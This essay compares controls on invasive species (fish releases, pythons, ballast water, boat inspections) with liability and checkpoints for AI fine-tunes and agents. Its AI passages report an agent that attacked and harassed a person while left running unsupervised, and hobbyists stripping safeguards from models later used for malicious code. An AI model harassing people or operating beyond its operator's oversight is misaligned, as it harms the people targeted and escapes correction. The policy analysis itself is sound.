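Western Confluence's *Colonel Mustard by the Dock with the Bucket* describes the Montana cases. At Lake Mary Ronan, two teenage boys saw a man dump a cooler of fish and wrote down his licence plate number. A state biologist poisoned the bay within hours, but at least two perch got away. By 2019 perch made up about 80% of the lake's biomass, and the state was spending $40,000 a year to restock the lake with salmon and trout.

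The case for making this releaser pay was very strong. There were witnesses and a licence plate, and the man pleaded guilty. State law also allowed a fine as large as the cost of undoing the damage, according to *Mosely v. Lake County*, the ruling on his appeal. But he argued that the local court had no power to order so much restitution, and the Montana Supreme Court decided the case on jurisdiction alone. A bill introduced in 1993 would have given local courts wider powers over such offences. The Montana Office of Budget and Program Planning's *Fiscal Note for HB0595* assumed that the bill would lead to one conviction every two years, each bringing in $1,500.

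The dozen or so prosecutions amount to about 2% of Montana's documented introductions. Most seem to have involved private ponds, where the owner is an obvious suspect, so the rate for public lakes must be lower. A letter in the Blaine County Journal (2016) says that most convictions came from citizens' tips. Scientific evidence has helped less. Chemical traces in the ear bones of two walleye caught in Swan Lake showed that the fish came from a lake more than 150 miles away, but did not show who had moved them. National Geographic reported that the reward for information was up to $35,250, about seven times the maximum fine.

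The Wyoming offender had filmed himself releasing the bass, according to the Wyoming Game and Fish Department's *Social media influencer sentenced for multiple fishing-related charges*. Other penalties probably hurt him more than the fine. He lost his hunting and fishing rights for ten years, and all 50 states honour such suspensions. He kept fishing and posting about it, and eventually received a 30-day jail sentence for breaking his probation. But Wyoming has not identified who released the perch in Saratoga Lake, which cost the state more than $130,000 to restore.

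In the Illinois case, a man imported more than 2,600 pounds of live catfish without a permit. Shaw Local's *Indiana man pleads guilty to importing fish into Plainfield lake* (2022) reports that the restitution went to the state's conservation police, so the amount is a poor measure of any harm the fish did to the lake.

Pet owners are probably harder to catch than anglers, because someone can release a snake at night without a boat, and few people would notice another snake. Boaters may carry mussels without knowing it. Prosecuting a boater for failing to clean or drain a boat is easier than proving that the boat brought mussels to a particular lake.

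### When the threat of paying deters

Suppose the fine for releasing an animal is $5,000 and the chance of getting caught is 1 in 1,000. The expected fine is

0.001 × $5,000 = $5

Many owners would spend more than the expected fine on petrol to take a snake to one of Florida's surrender days. For the expected fine to equal Wyoming's $130,000 bill for Saratoga Lake, the actual fine would have to be $130 million. At Montana's 2% prosecution rate, a $5,000 fine amounts to an expected fine of $100, and the actual fine would still have to be $6.5 million to match the Saratoga Lake bill.

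Repeat offenders are more likely to be prosecuted. Some Montana anglers reportedly move a species from lake to lake, fishing each population boom before it collapses. If each release carries a 2% chance of prosecution, someone who does this ten times has an 18% chance of being prosecuted at least once. People may also overestimate the risk after a well-publicised case, and many obey the law regardless of the risk.

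Compensation claims face several obstacles at once, and the chances multiply. If H is the harm, the releaser can expect to pay

H × t × c × s

where t is the chance that someone traces the releaser, c is the chance that a court then holds them responsible, and s is the share of the award they can afford. With made-up values of 10%, 50% and 20%, the releaser expects to pay 1% of the harm. Switching from fault to strict liability would raise c. But even if it doubled c to 100%, the releaser would still expect to pay only 2%.

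**Tracing** is the main obstacle in the fish cases, and it defeated any claim over the first Everglades pythons.

**Causation** is hard to prove when many people release the same species. Even a list of everyone who released a python near Flamingo before 1985 wouldn't show whose snakes founded the population. Each owner could argue that the population would have become established without their snakes. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), where a woman couldn't identify which company had made the drug that injured her. The court let her recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This is feasible for drug companies because they have sales records, but pet owners don't keep records of the snakes they release.

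A releaser's wealth limits how much a fine can deter them. Raising a fine from $20,000 to $2 million does little more to deter someone who has only $20,000, unless they could go to prison for not paying.

Delay further weakens the threat of having to pay. At 5% interest, paying $5,000 in fifteen years is equivalent to paying about $2,400 today. Biologists took at least that long to recognise the Everglades population. By then the releaser may have died or moved away, or the deadline for a claim may have passed. Wyoming avoids the deadline problem by having no time limit for prosecuting wildlife crimes.

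### Collecting the money in advance

A bond is a deposit that someone loses if they cause harm. Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that firms whose activities might damage the environment should deposit enough to cover the largest damage that seemed possible. They would get the money back, with interest, as they showed that the damage had not happened. Thomas and Randall (2000) studied incentives for people who deliberately introduce species, since the benefits of an introduction often come before the damage.

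For pet snakes, a buyer could pay a deposit at the shop and get it back by surrendering the snake or proving that it had died. An owner who let the snake go would lose the money even if nobody traced the release to them. The snakes would need microchips so that owners couldn't claim the deposit with somebody else's snake. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1993) pointed out weaknesses of bonds in general. Large deposits require money up front that many people don't have, and whoever holds a deposit may be tempted to keep it.

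A levy is a charge that nobody gets back. Suppose one owner in twenty releases a snake, one release in a thousand founds a population, and each population costs $1 million. The right levy per snake would be

1/20 × 1/1,000 × $1,000,000 = $50

A $50 levy would raise the price of a $20 hatchling to $70. This would discourage some impulse buyers and pay for removing snakes, but it would give owners no reason to keep a snake after buying it. Knowler and Barbier (2005) examined similar charges for nurseries that import exotic plants. A high levy or deposit would encourage smuggling.

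Compulsory insurance provides money to compensate victims and gives insurers a reason to check on their customers. It works best when insurers have enough data on past losses to calculate a premium. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate harm, so an owner who deliberately released a snake might not be covered.

### A hobbyist's fine-tune

Suppose a hobbyist removes the safeguards from a language model, and a criminal uses the model to write malicious code that shuts down a clinic. The clinic could sue the hobbyist, but it would first have to find out which model the criminal used and who was behind the account that published it. It would then have to show that the attack depended on that model, even though thousands of similar ones were available. A court might also decide that the criminal, rather than the hobbyist, was legally responsible. Even if the clinic won, the hobbyist probably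 couldn't pay for the damage.

A claim over a deepfake model of one private person is much stronger, because the maker chose the victim and the training pictures may prove it. The DEFIANCE Act, which the US Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims of sexual deepfakes recover damages of $150,000 or more. A fixed sum helps victims who can't put a figure on their loss. But the bill targets people who make or share the images, so someone who supplied only the model might escape liability.

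The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable if a defect injures or kills someone, causes medically recognised psychological harm, or destroys private property or data. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can become liable as its manufacturer.

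These rules could have covered many publishers of safety-modified models, but the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble adds that posting such software on an open repository doesn't in itself count as putting it on the market. Someone who gives a fine-tune away will therefore normally be exempt, however dangerous the model is, but may not be if they charge for it.

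A company that builds a free fine-tune into a paid product is liable for defects in that product, including those that come from the fine-tune. Holding the company responsible is sensible because it can test the model and buy insurance, but this doesn't help when a criminal downloads the model directly.

Requiring a bond for each upload would be clumsy. A $100 deposit on each of Hugging Face's two million models would tie up $200 million, mostly for models that hardly anyone downloads. A $100 deposit per account would be more practical, but the roughly 1,300 accounts that Sokhansanj found with safety-modified models would have deposited only $130,000 in total, too little to compensate for one serious attack. The deposits might still discourage banned users from opening new accounts.

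### An agent's operator

An operator is much more like the keeper of an animal, because an operator can usually still switch the agent off. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, had told it to reply to people without asking first and left it running after the attack. A court might well call that careless. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred people who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

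Stone and Stone suggest applying strict liability to some kinds of AI, as the law does to dangerous animals, and the gentler rule for pets to others. They cite Nichols's *The First Byte Rule* (2023), whose title plays on the one-bite rule. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun's operator might have avoided strict liability for the agent's first attack but not for a second, because by then the operator would have known what the agent could do.

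The one-bite rule would be hard to apply to agents because an operator can give an agent a new model, new instructions and a new name in a few minutes. A court would then have to decide whether the old agent's behaviour was a warning about the new one. After Shambaugh's story became public, anyone running a similar agent also arguably had reason to know that it might harass people. If courts accepted that, every operator of a similar agent could lose the rule's protection because of one agent's attack.

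In the United States, free-speech law also limits strict liability for what agents write. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least when the subject is of public concern. A victim of an agent's false statements might therefore have to prove that its operator was negligent, even if the law made operators strictly liable for their agents, as it does keepers of tigers. Negligence can be difficult to prove. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court found that OpenAI had not been negligent, and the company's warnings about errors also helped its case.

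In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped victims prove fault. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI did. The presumption would have applied to someone using AI privately only if they had interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Product Liability Directive is aimed at manufacturers and suppliers rather than operators, so victims of a careless operator must mostly rely on national fault rules.

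Insurance suits agents better than fine-tunes. If one unattended agent in a thousand did $10,000 of damage in a year, the basic annual cost of cover would be $10 per agent. Companies that sell access to models could require proof of insurance or a deposit before letting an agent run unsupervised. Stone and Stone propose letting regulators require a robot's registered owner to demonstrate control of it within a fixed time. Similarly, an agent's operator could recover a deposit by showing that the agent had stopped.

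People who run agents on open-weight models at home could avoid such checks. The $10 premium also depends on losses being small and fairly independent. If one agent could do billions of dollars of damage, insurers would probably cap what they paid, leaving victims to bear most of the loss.

### Moving the bill to developers and host sites

American lawsuits usually target the companies that develop base models, because they are easy to find and usually have money. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a product liability claim against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before he killed himself. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026. That month, a woman sued xAI over sexualised fake images of her that its chatbot Grok had made. In both cases the company ran the service itself. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to alter has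 much less control over what others do with them.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable, much as a company that uses explosives is. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces a standard legal test, under which an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use.

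The test could fit an AI system that might help cause a disaster. It fits most of the harms in this comparison poorly, because a deepfake or a defamatory post does no physical harm. Software that runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers may also count as in common use. Legislators would probably need to write a new rule for such cases.

Weil also addresses disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. He would let courts add punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 million, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a revealing near miss. To make the developer face the full expected cost, the court would have to add $1 billion after the near miss:

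$1 million ÷ 0.001 = $1 billion

A large developer might be able to pay that, especially with the compulsory insurance that Weil also proposes. But the calculation depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well, and a court could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

American legislators have proposed less drastic rules. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also make some people who substantially modify a system liable as though they had developed it. A Rhode Island bill from the same year, which is closer to Weil's approach, would make model developers liable, without proof of carelessness, for some harms to people who weren't using the model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers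 who disclosed enough about their systems from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI.

ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, opposes broad liability for base-model developers. In comments on draft federal guidance, it argued that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is often someone further down the supply chain who knows how a model will be used. ICLE also warned that heavy obligations on developers could shut down open projects and push people towards models from other countries.

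The least-cost test sometimes counts against developers, however. A developer can filter adult images out of its training data once, as Stability AI did for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, while a victim would have to pursue thousands of uploaders. So it seems fair to make developers liable if they fail to take such reasonable precautions. Holding them strictly liable for whatever strangers do to a model is harder to justify, since even a careful developer can't prevent every modification.

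A company that sells access to a model can raise its price slightly to cover future claims, but a developer that gives its weights away cannot. That developer would bear the cost of every misuse while others enjoyed most of the benefits, so even a modest risk of lawsuits might persuade it to stop publishing. Universities and small laboratories would probably stop first. Large foreign developers such as Alibaba might carry on, since an American judgment may be hard to enforce against a Chinese company with few assets in the United States.

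Host sites can better prevent harm from an individual fine-tune because they can remove it. Strict liability for every upload would still be excessive, since no site can closely examine two million models, and a host worried about being sued would delete many useful ones. Holding hosts liable only after a warning is more reasonable. The EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly this way: a host can lose its legal protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly. In the United States, a host would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

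A warning-based rule resembles the one-bite rule, but applies to a company that can be identified and has some money to pay damages. Hugging Face, for example, might have to pay if a woman reported a model used to make deepfakes of her and it was still online a month later, but not merely because a stranger had uploaded it.

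## Ballast water rules and inspection in port

Lists of banned species do little about animals that nobody means to carry, and a ship's crew can't see what is living in the ballast tanks. Fines and lawsuits fail when nobody can trace a release, and by the time a new mussel turns up in a harbour, thousands of ships may have pumped out ballast water there. Governments therefore regulate the vector, with rules that apply to all ballast water whatever species it holds.

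This approach has worked very well in North America's Great Lakes, where discoveries of new invaders fell by about 85% after Canada and the United States made every ocean-going ship flush its tanks with seawater and then inspected them all. A global treaty has since put treatment equipment on nearly all large ships. But when laboratories tested these systems in service, roughly 30% or more let through too many of the larger organisms, and port inspectors rarely test the water. Small boats, which carry mussels between lakes when they are towed on trailers, are even harder to check.

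### How species travel in ballast water

A ship takes on ballast water where it unloads its cargo and pumps it out where it picks up the next load. The pumps draw in anything small enough to pass the intake grilles, including plankton, bacteria, fish eggs and the larvae of animals that hardly move as adults. Adult zebra mussels, for example, stay fixed to rocks, but their larvae drift for weeks, long enough for a ship to carry them across an ocean. Mud also settles in the tank and can hold eggs that stay dormant for years.

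A rule on a vector such as ballast water covers every species it carries, even those that no scientist has described. Officials don't have to predict which species will do harm, so they avoid the years of delay that come with listing them. But every shipowner has to pay, including those whose water would have done no damage. Rules about tanks also don't stop the many species that cross oceans attached to the outside of hulls.

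### What the Convention requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004. The treaty could take effect only a year after 30 countries with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had joined, and it did so in September 2017. RINA's *The BWM Convention compliance myth* attributes the thirteen-year delay to slow ratification. The United States never joined but has its own similar rules.

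The Convention's older standard, D-1, requires ships to exchange their ballast water at sea, if possible at least 200 nautical miles from land and in water at least 200 metres deep. Coastal organisms mostly die in the open ocean, and ocean organisms rarely do well in a harbour. A ship must replace at least 95% of the water, or pump three times the tank's volume through it. These amount to the same thing if the water in the tank mixes completely. After a crew has pumped through n tank volumes, the share of the original water left is

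e^(−n)

and for n = 3 that is 5%. Real tanks have corners and mud where mixing is poor, and exchange can be dangerous in a storm.

The newer standard, D-2, limits what may be alive in the water when it leaves the ship.

| What is in the discharged water | Limit |
|---|---|
| Organisms 50 micrometres or larger | Fewer than 10 viable per cubic metre |
| Organisms from 10 up to 50 micrometres | Fewer than 10 viable per millilitre |
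| Cholera bacteria | Less than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres |
| *E. coli* bacteria | Less than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
| Intestinal enterococci | Less than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

Fifty micrometres is about the width of a fine human hair, so the top row mostly concerns tiny animals and larvae. "Viable" means able to reproduce. The limit for the smaller organisms is a million times looser, because a cubic metre contains a million millilitres.

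D-2 greatly reduces propagule pressure but does not bring it close to zero. A large bulk carrier discharging 50,000 cubic metres can legally release almost 500,000 of the larger viable organisms, so the International Chamber of Shipping's *ICS Driving Practical Ballast Water Outcomes for Global Shipping* is wrong to describe D-2 as allowing no viable invasive organisms. These organisms belong to many species and scatter quickly, which makes them much less dangerous than half a million mussels in one bay. Still, Cassey and colleagues found that the chance of establishment rises fastest between 10 and 100 individuals.

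Ships built since 8 September 2017 must meet D-2 from delivery. Deadlines for older ships depended on their survey dates, and the last fell on 8 September 2024. To comply, nearly all owners have installed a treatment system, which usually filters the water and then kills the remaining organisms with ultraviolet light or chlorine.

Several checks are supposed to show that a treatment system works. Before a manufacturer can sell a system for use under the Convention, a government must give it type approval, based on tests of a sample unit on land and at sea. The early tests were fairly lenient. According to Marine Link, a shipping news site, the guidelines didn't require manufacturers to test their systems in fresh water or at different temperatures.

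Each ship of 400 gross tonnage or more must pass a survey and carry a certificate, which lasts up to five years. It also needs a plan for managing its ballast water and a record book in which the crew enters every intake and discharge. Inspectors in a foreign port may check the certificate and the record book and take a sample of the water, but they must not unduly delay a ship while a laboratory analyses the sample.

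### What inspectors found on board

A ship's flag state, the country where its owner registers it, has the main responsibility for enforcing the rules. Some flag states are lax, so countries also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. They share the results through regional agreements, such as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) for Europe and Canada.

Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found something wrong in 9,879 of them, according to the organization's *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships 688 times, holding each one in port until its owner fixed the problem, and banned 19 ships from their ports. They also rank flag states by their ships' records. Between 2023 and 2025, 44 of 138 inspections of ships under Cameroon's flag led to detention, compared with 23 of 1,742 for ships under Norway's. Members inspect ships more often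 if their flag has a bad record, so owners have a reason to choose a flag with a good one.

From September to November 2025, the Paris group and its Asia-Pacific counterpart, the Tokyo MOU, ran a joint campaign on ballast water. Inspectors worked through ten questions on each ship, such as whether it had a valid certificate and whether the treatment system was working. Other regions joined, and *PSC CIC on Ballast Water Management (BWM)*, an analysis by the commercial data firm RiSK4SEA, gives comparable figures for four of them.

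| Region | Inspections | Ballast water deficiencies | Deficiencies per 100 inspections | Ships detained over ballast water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific (Tokyo) | 7,895 | 1,501 | 19 | 29 (0.37%) |
| Europe and Canada (Paris) | 3,719 | 587 | 16 | 13 (0.35%) |
| Mediterranean | 1,420 | 264 | 19 | 26 (1.83%) |
| Black Sea | 1,019 | 119 | 12 | 17 (1.67%) |

The official figures differ slightly. The Tokyo MOU's *Preliminary Results of the CIC on Ballast Water Management, 2004* (2004 is the year of the Convention) reports 9,244 inspections. Inspectors used the campaign's questions in 6,930 of these and detained 30 ships over ballast water. The Mediterranean group, the Med MoU (2026), counted 20 such detentions rather than 26.

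Inspectors in the Black Sea found the fewest deficiencies per inspection but detained ships at more than four times Tokyo's rate. Fifteen of the 17 detentions took place in two Russian ports, Tuapse and Novorossiysk, and Tuapse alone detained nine ships in 75 inspections. Those ports may get worse ships, or their inspectors may be stricter. The counts don't show which, so detentions are a doubtful measure of how well ships in different regions comply.

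Ships did best on paperwork they only had to keep on board. In West and Central Africa, the Abuja MoU's *Report of the Concentrated Inspection Campaign (RCIC 2025)* recorded 601 ships with a valid certificate and none without one. Record books, which crews have to keep up to date, caused more problems, accounting for 921 of the 2,466 deficiencies in RiSK4SEA's count, though only three of those justified detention. The treatment system accounted for 462 deficiencies, of which 51 justified detention.

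The Paris MoU (2026) drew the same distinction when its committee reviewed the campaign in May. Most ships had the core documents, but the equipment often had faults and crews didn't always know the procedures. Even the documents may have looked better than usual, because the Paris MoU's *Joint concentrated inspection campaign on Ballast Water Management* (2025) announced the inspections a month ahead. In *Ballast water failings in four key areas* (Andrews, 2026), an engineer at DNV, a company that surveys ships, said many owners asked for help around the start of the campaign because they had realised their papers weren't in order.

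### What laboratories found in the water

Only four of the 2,466 deficiencies were for failing to meet the D-2 discharge standard, but water samples suggest that many more ships fail it. Global TestNet, an association of testing organisations, told the IMO in 2024 that 29% to 44% of systems in operation were failing for organisms of 50 micrometres or larger. Testers routinely found more than 100 of these organisms per cubic metre, ten times the limit. If the 6,930 ships in Tokyo's campaign failed at the lower rate, about 2,000 would have been over the limit.

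The Maritime Executive's *Up to a Third of BWTS Are Failing Port State Inspections* (2024) reports these figures under a misleading headline. The systems failed biological tests, which a ship can fail while passing every inspection in port. *Implementation of the Ballast Water Management Convention*, by Bailey, Henein and colleagues, gives an even worse estimate, from a 2024 workshop of scientists, regulators and engineers, of about 50% compliance for the larger organisms. Neither figure comes from a random sample of the world's ships, and Global TestNet's members earn money from testing. But the gap between a failure rate of 29% or more and four recorded violations is far too large for such biases to explain.

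Most ballast water management systems work when they are new. *Ballast water management systems kill 93-95% of organisms, major international study demonstrates* (Wilson, 2024) summarises Global TestNet's data from 2,052 tests of newly installed systems, of which 11% failed. On average, the systems removed 93.3% of the larger organisms. The Maritime Executive gives a lower failure rate for newly installed systems, 5%.

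That sounds good, but it would often not be enough. If a fraction r of the organisms is removed from water that held N per cubic metre, the number left is

N × (1 − r)

With r = 0.933, this is below 10 only if N is below about 150. Harbour water can easily contain thousands of organisms per cubic metre, and at 10,000 a system would have to remove more than 99.9% of them. Most of the new systems passed, so the average must combine many that removed nearly everything with a few that did very badly. Some ships even discharged more organisms than they had taken in, because clean water had gone into dirty tanks or mixed with untreated water through an open valve.

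Inspectors could catch the worst ships without a full laboratory test. Suppose they filter 100 litres of the discharge, a tenth of a cubic metre, and fail any ship with five or more living organisms of the larger size. At ten times the legal limit, or 100 organisms per cubic metre, the sample would contain ten on average. If organisms are spread randomly through the water, that ship would fail 97% of the time. A ship right at the limit would average one organism per sample and fail less than once in 250 tests. Actual results would be less accurate, because organisms tend to clump together in real tanks and somebody has to judge which are alive. Still, violations of ten times the limit are fairly easy to detect, and ports record so few mainly because they seldom check for them.

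They also have little reason to look yet. The IMO has treated the Convention's first years as a period for gathering experience, in which a ship doesn't face penalties just because its treated water fails a test. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* explains that this leniency will end when amendments take effect, probably in spring 2028, though the International Chamber of Shipping expects autumn. An IMO committee approved the amendments in spring 2026 and was due to adopt them at its next session late in the year. The amendments would require biological tests at two of the regular surveys in each certificate's five-year cycle.

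This would be an improvement, because for the first time every large ship would have to show that its water was clean. But owners know when a survey is coming and can scrub the tanks beforehand. Bailey and colleagues recommend adding random tests, which would better show how ships normally perform.

### Why the equipment fails

Shipowners blame the equipment and the water. *Ballast Water Management 2025 Industry Survey Results*, from the large shipowners' association BIMCO, covers 37 companies with 3,231 ships, 97% of which had an approved system. The companies described repeated alarms and sudden shutdowns, often while the crew was busy loading cargo. Muddy water in rivers and estuaries clogs filters and blocks ultraviolet light, and the water in some ports is always muddy. Spare parts frequently took more than two months to arrive. Meanwhile, crews relied on fallback measures, such as exchanging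 water at sea, and inspectors disagreed about whether these were acceptable.

Manufacturers put more of the blame on owners. In Marine Link's *Inspection Campaign Identifies System as Main Cause of Ballast Water Treatment Compliance* (2026), Charlène Ceresola of BIO-UV, which makes treatment systems, says "you cannot fix a neglected system the day before an inspection", but also criticises some suppliers for poor support after a sale.

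Both sides have an interest in the answer, and both are probably partly right. About a third of the companies in BIMCO's survey trained crews only on board. But companies with more training didn't report materially fewer system failures, so better training alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. Global TestNet's list of causes includes some that support each side: dirty tanks, valves in the wrong position, poor maintenance and mistakes by crews who didn't understand the system. BIMCO's survey was voluntary and wasn't designed to measure compliance, so it can help explain why ships fail but can't be used to estimate how many do.

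### The Great Lakes

The best evidence that ballast rules can reduce invasions comes from the Great Lakes, and it concerns a simpler method than D-2. The St. Lawrence Seaway opened in 1959 and gave ocean-going ships easy access to the lakes. From then until 2006, people discovered a new established invader every six or seven months on average, according to ecologist Anthony Ricciardi's article in The Conversation, *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*. Nearly two-thirds of those species had arrived in ballast water.

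Canada and the United States first tried to stop this in 1993 by requiring ships to exchange fresh water for seawater before entering. *Bridging Troubled Waters* (Holeck, Mills and colleagues, 2004) reported that the apparent rate of invasion then went up. The rule applied only to ships that declared ballast on board, and during the 1990s more than 90% of arriving ships declared none. Their "empty" tanks still held puddles and mud. After unloading, these ships took on lake water and discharged it at another lake port, along with whatever had been living in the mud.

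Canada closed this gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008. All ships from overseas had to flush even nearly empty tanks with ocean water, so that anything left in them was salty. Salt kills most freshwater organisms, and the sea creatures that come aboard with the ocean water can't live in a lake. Inspectors checked every ship. *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) compared three periods of thirteen years.

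| Period | Rules | New invaders discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | Almost none | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Exchange for ships declaring ballast | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Flushing for all ships from overseas | 4 |

The 85% is the fall from 26 to 4. Measured against the first period, the fall is 79%. The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. If discoveries had continued independently of one another at the first period's rate, the probability of four or fewer in thirteen years would be about 1 in 26,000.

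It is harder to show that flushing caused the whole decline. If two-thirds of invaders came in ballast water, about 17 of the 26 species found in the middle period did, and about nine came by other routes such as the aquarium trade and live bait. A perfect ballast rule would have prevented the 17 and left the nine, but only four turned up. Flushing could account for at most about 17 of the 22 fewer discoveries, or roughly three-quarters, unless ballast water's share had risen by then. The rest of the decline could be chance, since a period that averages nine discoveries would have four or fewer about one time in twenty. The other routes may also have become less dangerous, although McGill University, where Ricciardi works, describes the trade in live organisms as still poorly regulated.

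The timing is also a little puzzling. Like the Everglades pythons, small aquatic animals can go unnoticed for a long time. Even if the rule had worked perfectly from the first day, species that arrived before 2006 should have kept turning up for years, and discoveries should have declined gradually. The abrupt drop suggests either that biologists find new species in the lakes quickly or that arrivals had already begun to fall. Some recent arrivals may also still be undiscovered, which would make the decline look larger than it was.

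Besides the dates, the case for flushing rests on a comparison of ballast tanks before and after the rule, which found far fewer organisms and species in ships that had flushed. According to a passage from the study in Ontario Out of Doors, a hunting and fishing magazine, several factors could have contributed to the fall in discoveries, but the regulation was the primary cause. That seems right, and the failure of the 1993 rule supports it by showing that discoveries didn't fall just because governments had begun to pay attention.

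Some of this success would be hard to repeat. Every ocean-going ship enters the lakes through the same river and locks, so inspectors can reach all of them. They can check a tank in minutes with a salinity meter and make a ship that fails keep its water on board. The meter reading is a proxy, but it is closely related to whether freshwater organisms have survived. A certificate for a treatment system is a much weaker proxy, because the system may have broken down since the last survey. Salt also offers little protection to a seaport, where many of the arriving species tolerate salt water.

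### Boats on trailers

The Convention has little effect on small boats. Pleasure craft under 50 metres long that can carry no more than 8 cubic metres of ballast don't have to meet the ordinary standards, and their flag state decides what counts as equivalent compliance. The Convention also generally excludes vessels that stay within one country's waters, as most boats towed between lakes do.

These boats can undo much of what the ship rules achieve. In October 2024, California officials found golden mussels, an Asian species, near the port of Stockton. They were the first known population in North America and probably arrived in a ship's ballast water. From there, any boat could carry them to the state's reservoirs. Adult mussels cling to hulls and motors and can survive for days or weeks out of water, while their larvae can travel unseen in water left in the bilge, the bait tank or the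 ballast bags of a wakeboarding boat. Some reservoirs responded by making boats wait about 30 days before launching, long enough for any mussels to dry out.

Many western states and Canadian provinces run inspection stations on main roads and at lakes, where drivers towing a boat must stop. An inspector asks where the boat has been, feels the hull for the gritty texture of young mussels, and checks that the owner has drained all the water. If there are mussels, the crew washes the boat with water at about 60°C. Some states then attach a wire seal between the boat and its trailer. An intact seal shows staff at the next lake that nobody has launched the boat since the inspection.

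| Programme | Boats inspected | Boats with mussels | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2020 | Nearly 650,000 | 100 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Alberta, 2024 | About 13,400 | 15 | 1 in 900 |

Colorado finds fewer mussels per inspection than Alberta, partly because it does most of its inspections at lakes, where the same local boats return often. Alberta concentrates on roads that lead into the province. The difference suggests that a limited number of inspectors would be better placed on roads near a border.

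The totals include only the boats that stopped. Skipping an open station is illegal in Alberta, and in 2024 the province raised the fine from $324 to several times that amount. But stations close at night and in winter, and small roads may not have one. If, for illustration, one boat in five got past Alberta's inspectors and those boats were as likely to carry mussels as the rest, about four contaminated boats would have entered undetected, in addition to the 15 that inspectors caught. The number would be higher if the people who avoid inspection are also the ones who don't clean their boats.

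As with python releases, stopping 80% of contaminated boats still leaves a considerable risk. If each boat that gets through has a 2% chance of founding a population, four boats a year give an 8% annual chance of at least one new population, and a 55% chance over ten years. Without inspections, 19 boats a year would give a 98% chance over the same ten years. Inspections are clearly worthwhile in this example, but mainly because they delay an invasion.

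Colorado's experience fits that pattern. For more than a decade, the state ran one of the largest inspection programmes in the country and had no established population of adult mussels. In 2022, biologists found adult zebra mussels in Highline Lake, near the Utah border. In 2025, they found large numbers in a private lake in Eagle County, which had no public ramp where inspectors could check boats. Nobody can say how many lakes would have been infested by then without the programme, because there is no similar state with the same boat traffic and no programme to compare it with.

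### What makes ships easier to inspect

The world has around 110,000 merchant ships, while the United States alone has about 12 million registered recreational boats.

| | Ocean-going ship | Boat on a trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number that stays with the hull for life | State registration, which may not cover canoes and other small craft |
| Insurance | Practically essential for trading | Often optional |
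| Places to check | A limited number of commercial ports | Thousands of ramps, many without staff, and private shores |
| Repeat visits | Frequent, with inspection records that ports share | Irregular, with few shared records |
| Cost of being stopped | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars a day | A lost weekend |
| Quick test of the actual hazard | Salinity for the Great Lakes; rarely used for D-2 | Looking and feeling for adults; larvae are invisible |

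Registration and repeat visits matter because they let inspectors follow up on a ship's past problems. A port that finds a broken treatment system can warn the ship's next port, and an owner who ignores the warning risks a detention that costs more than the repair. Insurers and banks add some pressure because they can insist on valid certificates. By contrast, a boater who drives past an inspection station at night may never meet the same inspector again.

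The most important condition may be that ships need ports. An owner can't earn money from cargo without delivering it, and inspectors can check the ship when it docks. The Paris MoU warns that a growing number of ships pass along Europe's coasts without calling at its ports, and that others have fraudulent registrations. Its inspectors have no regular way to reach the first group and can't rely on the papers of the second. A boater needs a lake but can usually choose among several, just as someone with a modified AI model can often choose among host sites.

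These conditions allow inspectors to reach ships, but they do not ensure that ships meet the discharge standard. Ships under D-2 have permanent identities, insurance and regular port calls, yet a large share of those tested still discharge too many living organisms. The Great Lakes programme dealt with the same kind of ships, but its inspectors could finish testing the ballast water before a ship moved on.

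## Inspection points for model uploads and AI agents

Inspection points are places that many releases pass through and where somebody can check them. For AI models, the main candidates are the few host sites where most people look for models, though a model doesn't have to go through them the way a cargo ship has to go through a port. An agent needs a model, a computer to run on and usually some accounts, and a different company may supply each, so these suppliers are the main candidates for agents.

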